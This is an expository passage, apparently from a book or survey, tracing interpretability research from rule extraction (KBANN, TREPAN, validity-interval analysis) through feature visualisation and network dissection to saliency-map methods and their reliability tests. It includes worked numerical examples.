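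The rules agreed with the networks on 99 per cent of the promoter training examples and 93 per cent of the splice-junction ones. When the network was wrong, agreement fell to 10 and 31 per cent. Towell and Shavlik think that extraction removes weak links that reflect coincidences in the training data. That helps with prediction, but it makes the rules a poor guide to the network's mistakes, which are often what a user most wants explained.

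They also tested the method on an artificial problem whose correct rules they knew. They damaged the rules in various ways before giving them to the network, to see whether training and extraction would repair them. On the simpler version, the method recovered the original rules in four cases out of five and added a few useless conditions in the fifth. On a harder version, 7 of 15 kinds of damage left the network unable to learn even its training examples, so there were no correct rules to extract.

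### Did the names stay true?

The names in the extracted rules come from the expert's original rules. These names are accurate only if, as Towell and Shavlik put it, training "does not significantly shift the meaning of units".

The zebra example shows how this can fail. Once the "horse-shaped" unit needs only two of its three features, it also activates for a cow, which has hooves and a long face. The network still gives the right answer because cows have no stripes, so there is no error for training to correct. The rule for zebras remains readable and accurate, but "horse-shaped" is the wrong name for one of its parts.

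In their first paper, Towell and Shavlik wrote that examining trained networks had validated the assumption that units keep their meanings during training. Two years later they wrote more cautiously that meanings were "usually" quite stable, and cited a 1986 paper by Richard Sutton that cast doubt on this in general. They judged stability by inspection and reported no measurement of it. A direct test would have compared each unit's activations with its original definition, on the same examples, before and after training.

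The published promoter rules give the assumption some support. Every condition in the new "minus-10" and "minus-35" rules still concerns the region the rule is named after. But these names refer to places, and a unit can change a lot while still concerning the same place. A unit named for a property, such as "horse-shaped", would be a harder test.

Towell and Shavlik also identified when the assumption is likely to fail. If the expert's rules lack a term that the task requires, training changes the existing units to make up for it, and their meanings often shift a lot. This is a serious weakness, because the point of the system was to improve incomplete rules. (Concept bottleneck models later used labelled examples to support such names.)

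One remedy was to add spare hidden units. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Craven and Shavlik, 1991), each spare unit read a stretch of 20 bases and started with no assigned role. The new units improved accuracy on splice junctions, and the rules extracted from them were short. For example, one unit responded to the bases C, A and G just before the junction. Most of the conditions reappeared when the researchers retrained the network on slightly different data. But nobody had a name for what these units detected, so Towell and colleagues labelled each by the position of its stretch of DNA until someone could work out its biological significance.

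### Thrun's objection

KBANN could explain only networks that had begun as rules. Thrun objected in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) that this left out most existing networks. When a representation is distributed, he wrote, individual hidden units "typically do not represent clear, logical entities", so converting each unit into a rule makes little sense. Researchers could build only networks with clearer units, but many of them attributed networks' ability to generalise to distributed representations, and Thrun did not want to discourage their use.

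He proposed proving rules about the network as a whole. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, that classifies a position as safe when this total is positive:

total = 4a − 2b − 1

Suppose we want to know whether every position with a ≥ 0.8 is safe. The rule is false if the total is zero or less for any such position. The lowest possible total is 4 × 0.8 − 2 × 1 − 1 = 0.2, so the rule is true whatever the value of b. We can then lower the threshold for a and test again, and the rule stays true for any threshold above 0.75.

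Thrun's method, validity-interval analysis, does the same for networks with several layers. It assumes that the rule is false, then repeatedly narrows the range of activations each unit could have, working forwards and backwards through the layers. A contradiction between these ranges proves the rule. But because the method considers each layer separately, the ranges can stay too wide to reveal a contradiction even when the rule is true.

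Thrun applied it to a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints, where an unsafe position would drive the arm into the table. Under one rule, the arm was safe if the second joint's angle was at most 90.5 degrees and the third's at most 27.3 degrees. That rule covered 17.1 per cent of all positions, and about 11 rules covered half. Coverage then grew very slowly, reaching only 84.4 per cent with 10,000 rules, because the remaining positions lay closer to the curved boundary between safe and unsafe.

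These rules are more trustworthy than Towell and Shavlik's because each has a proof, but they go straight from joint angles to "safe", with no intermediate concepts. Thrun also doubted that every network has an accurate and compact set of rules, writing that "neural networks are their own best description". His robot arm example supports this doubt, at least for rules that set a separate limit on each input.

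### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* in 1995. TREPAN treats the network as a black box that can classify any input, and uses its classifications to grow a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as "is cholesterol above 200?", that ends in a classification.

Programs had long been able to learn decision trees from data, but each test divides the examples among its branches, so tests near the bottom of the tree may be based on only a handful. TREPAN can generate more examples and use the network to classify them. If it needs examples of men with high cholesterol, it fixes those two values and fills in the others at random, according to how common they are in the training data. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test.

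The next place to extend the tree is wherever this quantity is largest:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the share of examples that arrive at point n in the tree, and fidelity(n) is how often the tree agrees with the network there. A point that 40 per cent of examples reach, with 90 per cent agreement, scores 0.04. A point that 10 per cent reach, with 50 per cent agreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN works on that one first.

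The tests can be M-of-N expressions. Craven and Shavlik give the example 2-of-{a, not b, c}, which is true when at least two of its three conditions hold. Written out in full, it is:

(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c)

Suppose a test requires at least two of three conditions: chest pain, an abnormal heart trace and high cholesterol. A patient with chest pain and high cholesterol passes even if the heart trace is normal, but a patient whose only problem is an abnormal trace does not. Four of the eight possible combinations pass. TREPAN builds such a test by starting with the best single condition and adding others one at a time, as long as each one improves the test.

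Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. They compared it with two programs that learned trees directly from the data, one of which, ID2-of-3, also used M-of-N tests. All figures are percentages on examples not used to train the networks or build the trees.

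| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Better of the two trees learned from data | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 74.6 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 95.9 |

On every task, the trees TREPAN learned from a network were more accurate than trees learned directly from the network's training data, and the difference was statistically significant on all tasks but promoters. M-of-N tests do not fully explain this advantage, since ID2-of-3 used them too. TREPAN's trees were also fairly small. For protein coding, they averaged 10 tests, compared with 155 for those built by C4.5, the standard program for learning trees.

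Although the tree agreed with the network on 85.7 per cent of promoter sequences, it failed to reproduce about six in ten of the network's errors, which limits its value as an explanation of the network. On a task with two possible answers, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. They disagreed on 14.3 per cent of sequences and their accuracies differed by 3 points, so the tree was right on about 5.7 per cent of sequences that the network got wrong, out of 9.4 per cent that the network got wrong in total. For heart disease, the same calculation shows that the tree repeated about nine in ten of the network's errors, so it was a much better guide to that network.

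Craven and Shavlik wanted users to have confidence in a network's decisions. They also wanted a readable tree to let people examine relationships that the network might have found in the data and whose importance nobody had recognised. Learning new concepts from machines later became a research aim in its own right. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) cites Ryszard Michalski's 1983 standard that the results of machine learning should resemble descriptions a human expert might write, with parts that people can grasp as single "chunks". TREPAN's experiments did not directly test whether its trees met this standard. Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility hard to measure, so they counted the tests and symbols in each tree.

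### Sorting the methods

By 1995 there were enough rule-extraction methods for Andrews and colleagues to propose a taxonomy. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists its five criteria: the language of the rules, how much of the network's structure the method uses, the quality of the rules, how much computation the method needs, and whether it works on different kinds of network. According to *Understanding the data*, quality includes accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility.

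Later surveys mostly repeat the criterion about structure, which Andrews and colleagues called "translucency". Decompositional methods, such as Towell and Shavlik's, extract rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them. Pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN, treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. Thrun's method is hard to classify because it uses every weight in the network but produces rules only about inputs and outputs.

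Translucency matters for anyone looking for concepts, because only a method that examines hidden units can reveal what those units represent. A TREPAN tree describes a network's behaviour in terms of its inputs. Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN could also explain a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each new case with stored examples and has no hidden units. A tree that agrees closely with a network is therefore not evidence that the network contains the tree's concepts. TREPAN's advantage is that it works on almost any network, while Towell and Shavlik's method needs one built from rules.

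Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) noted in *Truth will come to light* that most of this work concerned networks in which information flows in one direction. For recurrent networks like Elman's, some researchers instead extracted finite-state machines, which are lists of states with rules for moving between them as each symbol arrives. Baron describes a network that learned to recognise strings of 0s and 1s without a certain pattern, and a machine that researchers then extracted from it, meant to do the same job.

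### Why rules did not carry over to images

Rule extraction never became a standard way to explain the deep image networks of the 2010s, partly because of their size. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a systematic review, found that most methods were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. In a deeper network, a decompositional method has to write rules for units in terms of the units in the layer below, and repeat this for each layer down to the input. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) concludes that explaining a deep network from end to end this way seems impractical.

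The other obstacle, which faster computers would not have removed, is that a rule is only as meaningful as its conditions. Experts already know what cholesterol levels, votes in Congress and the base at a given position in a gene mean, but a single pixel has no fixed meaning. The pixel in row 12, column 40 may show part of a stripe in one photograph and sky in the next, and moving the camera slightly changes what it shows. A rule that combined hundreds of pixel values could describe a network's behaviour perfectly without helping a person understand it. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) makes a similar point about rules that link single pixels to a class.

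TREPAN's invented examples would also be a problem for images. TREPAN chooses each value separately, which can produce a reasonably believable patient but would turn an image into coloured static. We can learn little about how a network classifies animals from how it classifies static.

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning* suggests extracting rules from the top layers of a deep network, whose units may respond to something more meaningful than pixels. The layerwise study gives this idea some support, since it found highly explainable rules in some layers. But extracting a rule doesn't reveal what its units stand for, so someone still has to work that out. In the first version of the four-animal classifier, "if A and B are both high, it is a tiger" is a correct rule, but it explains the classification only to someone who knows that A responds to stripes and B to big cats.

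## What did people find when they looked inside deep vision networks?

Hinton could work out what his hidden units responded to from their weights alone. In a network that processes photographs, the weights form a recognisable picture only in the first layer. Units in later layers take their inputs from other units, which are also unlabelled. Researchers therefore studied them much as physiologists study brain cells, by looking for the images that activate each one most.

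### Finding or making a unit's favourite image

The easy way to find out what a unit responds to is to run thousands of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) described several problems with this in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Someone has to decide how many images to keep and what they have in common, and perhaps only part of each image matters. If every top image shows a dog on a lawn, the unit may be responding to the dog or to the lawn.

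Their alternative, activation maximisation, makes an image from scratch. It starts with random pixels and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation. It then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this until the activation stops rising. The calculation resembles back-propagation, except that it changes the image and leaves the weights alone. The goal is:

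x* = arg max h(x), with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without fixing this length at ρ, the procedure could raise the activation indefinitely by making the pixels more extreme. Take a first-layer unit with two inputs and weights of 3 and 4. The input of length 1 that activates it most is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This input has the same proportions as the weights, so in the first layer the method only reproduces what the weights already show, but it becomes useful in higher layers.

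Erhan and colleagues tried the method on networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. They started from nine different random images for each unit and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer units in the digit networks responded most strongly to shapes like incomplete digits, and some units in the natural-image networks responded most strongly to corners. But with patches 20 pixels wide, the runs no longer ended in similar patterns, and Erhan and colleagues doubted that units in networks for large images would respond most strongly to anything so simple.

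### Cats, faces and grass

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, applied both methods to a much larger network. They trained it without labels for three days on 16,000 processor cores, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had to reconstruct each frame from its hidden activations, with a penalty that encouraged most activations to stay low. With the "grandmother cell" in mind, Le and colleagues then asked whether any unit had become a face detector.

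They tested the units on 37,000 images, about a third of them faces. The best unit was right 81.7 per cent of the time, while answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8 per cent. The images that activated it most were faces, and activation maximisation also produced a face. The best units for cats and human bodies scored about 75 and 77 per cent on similar tests.

The cat unit was therefore only ten percentage points better than never answering "cat". Le and colleagues also chose each unit and its threshold using the test images, which inflates the scores somewhat. Their control experiments are more persuasive. Before training, the network's best face unit scored 67 per cent. When they removed the frames that contained faces and trained the network again, the best unit scored 72.5 per cent, so much of the original face unit's performance came from the faces in the videos.

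Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced the nine strongest activations of each filter back to the pixels to see which part of each image had activated the filter. For each activation, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. The patches that activated one filter seemed to have almost nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the filter was responding to the grass in their backgrounds.

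The network was similar to AlexNet and had learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into 1,000 classes. Filters in its second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The pictures also revealed faults in AlexNet's first two layers, and Zeiler and Fergus improved accuracy by using smaller filters and applying them at more closely spaced positions.

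They also covered parts of photographs with a grey square to see what changed, a method that was an early relative of the saliency map. In one photograph, the most active filter responded to people's faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on a dog, so that filter was a poor guide to what mattered for the answer.

By the time Chris Olah and two colleagues at Google published *Feature Visualization* (2017), researchers had spent years on a problem with activation maximisation. In a deep network, it tends to produce something like static, which activates the unit strongly but looks nothing like a photograph. Researchers can counter this by penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, requiring the image to keep activating the unit when it is shifted or rotated slightly, or using a separate model of what natural images look like. The last method gives the most realistic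 pictures, but it may be unclear how much of a picture comes from the unit and how much from the separate model.

A single picture can also mislead. For one unit, the method drew the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several different images that all activated the unit, and some had no eyes. The unit responded mainly to the texture of fur, and a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture activated it too. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports a similar case, in which the image that most activated a unit blended a yellow dog with a bathtub.

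### Objects in a network that learned scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The network developed object detectors even though it had never received a label for an object.

They began by removing objects from photographs that the network had classified correctly. At each step they removed the object that affected the network's score least, and they stopped when the network misclassified the scene. The bed was among the last objects left in 87 per cent of bedrooms, and the bookcase in 96 per cent of bookshops. This suggested that the network recognised scenes by the objects in them.

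To see whether single units detected these contents, Zhou and colleagues showed paid online workers the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly. The workers named the common theme and marked any regions that did not fit it. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage, 141 detected objects. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each lamp unit responded most to a particular type of lamp. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet, where the labels do name objects, had fewer object detectors.

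Zhou and colleagues also asked why units had emerged for these objects and not others. The number of units that detected an object correlated only moderately (0.54) with how common the object was in photographs of places. It correlated more strongly (0.84) with the number of scene types for which that object was the most informative clue. This fits Hinton's explanation that networks learn the distinctions useful for their task, which he gave to account for the missing concept of sex in his family-tree network.

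These detectors raised hopes because nobody had trained the network to form them. Towell and Shavlik's networks had named hidden units only because an expert supplied the names beforehand. This network was trained only on final answers, yet it had broken its task into parts that people already had words for. If this was common, researchers could hope to explain a decision by listing the objects behind it. They might also get detectors for many things without paying anyone to label them, and Zhou and colleagues did use their network to locate objects while it classified scenes. Bau and colleagues later described the possibility that people could "simply read out the separated factors".

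Scenes are a favourable case for finding interpretable concepts, however. Zhou and colleagues point out that objects largely define a place, but that it is much less clear which parts of an object are useful for recognising it. A network need not recognise a face by the parts that have names, such as the nose.

### Are single units special?

There was already a reason to doubt that single units were the right place to look. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the images that most excited single units with the images that scored highest along random directions. If a layer's activations are a₁, a₂ and so on, a random direction gives each image the score

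v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …

where the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on are random. They did this for handwritten digits and for AlexNet. The top images along a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single unit. They concluded that meaning probably belongs to "the space, rather than the individual units".

If they were right, the lamp units would be less remarkable, since a random mixture of units might have looked just as meaningful. But Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and looked only at the top few. Similar photographs tend to produce similar activations, so the images furthest along almost any direction will probably look alike. Szegedy and colleagues noted that this kind of analysis does not explain what happens for the rest of the inputs.

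Judging by eye was a weakness of the whole field at the time. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls the subjectivity of such interpretations a major limitation, since they usually depend on visual inspection by the people who invented the method.

### Scoring a unit

Network Dissection replaced these impressions with a score. Bau and colleagues combined five image collections into a dataset called Broden, in which people had outlined most of the objects, parts and materials by hand. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

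Let M(x) be the region of image x where a unit's activation is in its top half per cent, and L(x) the region that people labelled with a given concept. The score, called intersection over union, is:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The numerator is the total area where the unit is active and the concept is present, and the denominator is the total area where at least one of these is true.

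Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels and the dataset contains 3,000 pixels of wheel. If 400 pixels are in both groups, the groups together cover 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, and the score for "wheel" is 400 / 3,600 = 0.11. If the dataset also contains 12,000 pixels of car and the unit is active on 700 of them, the score for "car" is 700 / 12,300 = 0.06. Both scores pass the threshold of 0.04, but the unit gets the label "wheel" because that score is higher, even though more of its activity falls on cars. In one network that Bau and colleagues displayed, units for houses, dogs, trains, plants and aeroplanes scored between 0.09 and 0.29.

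The score is biased against common concepts. The active region covers only half a per cent of the dataset, so if a concept covered a fifth of the dataset, even a unit active only on that concept would score at most about 0.005 / 0.2 = 0.025 and get no label. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will also score badly if its concept is missing from Broden, even if the concept is clear to a person.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) described the method more fully and included counts of named units in a version of AlexNet that classified places. The table below covers units for which people had written a description that other people then accepted. It leaves out the smaller groups for materials, parts and scenes.

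| Layer | Units with an accepted description | Colours | Textures | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 |

The mix of concepts also depended on the training task. A network that learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour units, probably because its inputs had no colour. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network to recognise places, two units that had detected dogs began to detect horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures. Further training may therefore make a unit's label wrong.

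### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues used their score to test Szegedy's claim that random directions are as meaningful as single units. Rotating AlexNet's filters cut the number of concepts with a detector by 80 per cent, which would not have happened if the claim were true.

The animal classifier shows how this can happen. In the version where unit A alone indicates stripes, the zebra is at (4, 0), the tiger at (4, 4), the lion at (0, 4) and the cow at (0, 0). Turning the axes by 45 degrees replaces A and B with (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2, which gives:

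- Zebra: (2.8, 2.8)
- Tiger: (5.7, 0)
- Lion: (2.8, −2.8)
- Cow: (0, 0)

The zebra and the lion now have the same value on the first axis, and the tiger and the cow have the same value on the second, so neither axis alone separates the striped animals from the others. No information is lost, because adding the two new values and dividing by √2 gives back A. The next layer can do this as part of its ordinary weighted sums.

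Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a rotated layer was no harder to learn from. When they retrained a network's upper layers from scratch, accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it. Two networks can therefore be almost equally accurate even if one has many more nameable units.

The rotated networks help to explain why Szegedy and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. One random combination looked like a convincing head detector when Zhou and colleagues viewed its top images, but it scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit. *Feature Visualization* partly supports both results, since random directions often seemed interpretable to Olah and colleagues, but less often than single units did. The evidence favours Bau's conclusion that units are more interpretable than random directions,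 but it doesn't show that they are more interpretable than carefully chosen ones.

### Concepts spread over several units

Fong and Vedaldi chose the directions carefully in Net2Vec, and their learned combinations of filters usually beat the best single filter.

Combining filters can raise the score for a concept even when each filter is accurate. Suppose 3,000 pixels show lamps, and one filter responds to table lamps and another to ceiling lamps. Each is active on 1,000 pixels, of which 900 are lamp, and the two regions do not overlap. Each filter alone scores 900 / 3,100 = 0.29 for "lamp", while the two together score 1,800 / 3,200 = 0.56. The scene network's six lamp units suggest that real networks often divide a concept in this way.

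A few filters may be enough to explain an object concept. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) reports that Fong and Vedaldi recommended using 16, which would be a small share of a layer with hundreds. Their comparison is somewhat biased towards combinations of filters over single ones, because the method fits the weights to labelled examples of the concept, and the network itself may never combine those filters.

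### Does accuracy depend on the readable units?

In a 2018 paper, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind switched units off to see which ones accuracy depended on. They also measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A unit's selectivity is (m − r) / (m + r), where m is its average activation for the class that activates it most and r is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for zebras and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy fell when they removed it. This was awkward for researchers who studied the units that were easiest to interpret because they believed those units mattered most.

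Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They switched off each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer and measured how much this harmed recognition of each kind of scene. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

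Removing those four units reduced accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4 to 64 per cent, on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5 per cent, but accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. With only those 20 units left, the network still scored 77.7 per cent for ski resorts, although it could no longer classify most other scenes. The pattern was similar for the other classes.

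The two studies are compatible. Morcos and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which falls by at most about 0.3 percentage points when a network with 365 equally common classes fails completely on one of them. They also measured selectivity for the network's output classes, but a tree detector is useful for many kinds of scene and so may not be very selective for any of them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found that the units that mattered to the most classes also matched labelled concepts most closely. This is good evidence that at least some interpretable units contribute to the network's classifications, though it again comes from scene classification.

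They found more direct evidence in a network that generates images. When they switched off 20 "tree" units in a generator of church scenes, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden came into view. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings where a door would make sense, but not in the sky.

### CLIP and the trouble with labels

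All these detectors responded to how things look. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, described units that also responded to written words in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied CLIP, a network that had learned to match images from the internet with their captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. The researchers compared it to a cell that neuroscientists had reported in a human patient in 2005. That cell responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

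These units came closer to what people mean by a concept than a fur detector does. But because the same unit could respond to a thing and to its written name, writing in a picture could override the object shown. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

Even the Spider-Man unit is hard to label accurately, because it responds to both the animal and the superhero, and neither "spider" nor "Spider-Man" covers both. Researchers have tried to fix this with more flexible labels. Lee and colleagues' *From Neural Activations to Concepts* describes a method that combines concepts with "and", "or" and "not", as in "(water or river) and not blue". These formulas match a unit's activity better than single words do. Another method generates a short description in ordinary language. A third, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP to choose the best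 match from 20,000 common English words, so nobody has to outline objects by hand.

A description can match a unit more closely without explaining it better. "Cat or fox or car" would describe the unit in *Feature Visualization* quite accurately, but it lists three concepts, and a long enough list could describe any unit. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives such polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, as one of the main reasons for preferring directions to single units. Lee and colleagues warn in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that representing a concept by one unit can be "overly simplistic", and report that the standard method is now to give every unit or filter a weight, as Net2Vec did.

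## Why did heatmaps stop being enough?

Even an accurate label on a unit doesn't explain why a network classified a particular photograph as it did. To explain that, researchers from about 2013 often drew saliency maps, which are heatmaps that colour each pixel by its influence on the answer. The maps were quick to make and easy to look at, but several experiments in 2017 and 2018 showed that some of them depended surprisingly little on what the network had learned.

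### From a gradient to a heatmap

Take a network with only two inputs, the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that it calculates its score for "zebra" like this:

score = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂

Raising the first pixel by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score, and raising the second by the same amount adds 0.05, so the gradient is (3, 0.5). A saliency map would colour the first pixel six times as strongly as the second.

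For very small changes to one photograph, a deep network's score behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the photograph. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed these weights, the gradients of the score, with back-propagation, as in activation maximisation. A colour pixel has three values, so they used the largest absolute value among its three gradients. The whole map needed a single backward pass through the network.

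Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps in a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects. With five guesses per image, they failed on 46.4 per cent of the test images, while the winner failed on 29.9 per cent. But their network had been trained only on image labels, not object positions.

The gradient measures how much the score would change if we altered a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to the current score. Suppose the score is 3 times one pixel's value plus 0.5 times another's. The first pixel has the larger gradient, but if the values are 0.1 and 0.9, the pixels contribute 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the second contributes more. Some methods therefore multiply the gradient by the input.

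Gradients can also miss an input that clearly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their solution, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline such as a black image and changes it gradually into the real input:

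attribution of input i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average gradient along the way

In the example, the gradient is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculated gradients for the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, because its filters respond to things like parts of objects. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in each filter's activation map, Aᵏ, to get a weight, αₖ, and then combines the maps:

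heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose two filters have weights of 2 and −1. Where their activations are 3 and 1, the heatmap has a value of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Where they are 1 and 4, the sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which Grad-CAM replaces with zero. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the heatmap is a coarse 14 by 14 grid. They added finer detail by multiplying the heatmap by a map from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative gradients at hidden units during the backward pass, which produces cleaner images. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

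LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no gradients and treats the network as a black box, as TREPAN did. It divides a photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the network's probability for each altered picture. Then it looks for a simple weighted sum of patches, g, that makes this total small:

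Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the network's probability for the altered picture z, z′ lists the patches still visible, and π(z) gives more weight to pictures closer to the original. The explanation shows only the few patches that matter most, ten in one example.

### Why heatmaps became the default

All of these methods work on a trained network without requiring anyone to retrain it, label new photographs or decide in advance which concepts to look for. They produce a picture that a person without technical training can at least look at. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) called saliency maps and similar importance scores the most popular form of interpretation.

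The maps could also reveal faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, so some students may have noticed the snow because they looked at the pictures twice, but that probably explains only a small part of the change.

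Sundararajan and colleagues noted that heatmap methods are hard to compare because when a map highlights something strange, the network may be using something strange or the method may be wrong. Nobody has a correct map to check against, since making one would require already knowing how the network decides. Researchers instead began to test whether maps changed when they should and only then.

### Shifted inputs and small changes

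In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built pairs of networks that gave identical answers. The first network in each pair read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second had the same weights but read the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and its first-layer constants cancelled the subtraction. Kindermans and colleagues argued that the two networks' heatmaps should therefore be identical too.

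In the two-pixel network, subtracting 1 from each input changes 0.1 and 0.9 to −0.9 and −0.1, and adding 3.5 to the output keeps the score the same. The gradient is still (3, 0.5), but multiplying it by the inputs now gives −2.7 and −0.05 instead of 0.3 and 0.45, so the first pixel appears to have counted heavily against "zebra".

In the experiment, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed, and gradient times input failed. Integrated Gradients passed with a black baseline but failed with a baseline of zeros. Kindermans and colleagues then added a faint drawing of a cat to every input instead of a constant, and again used constants to cancel it. The cat appeared in the maps for a digit, even in those from Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

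Integrated Gradients fails here partly because a zero baseline represents black for the first network and white for the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different things. Shifting the baseline together with the inputs would make the maps match again. Two people can therefore get different explanations of the same decision by choosing different baselines, and the method does not determine which baseline is right.

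In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and searched for changes to a photograph that were too small for a person to notice and kept the predicted label, but altered the heatmap as much as possible. In one case, the network classified a photograph as a trailer truck both times, but the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Random changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel also altered the heatmaps. Across 512 photographs, an average of fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate of the three heatmap methods tested.

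A gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, but that sensitivity can differ greatly at an input nearby. The fragility is therefore in the network, and Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the maps were false. But even a correct map is little help to a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan looks malignant if a little scanner noise would have changed it.

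### Maps of networks that had learned nothing

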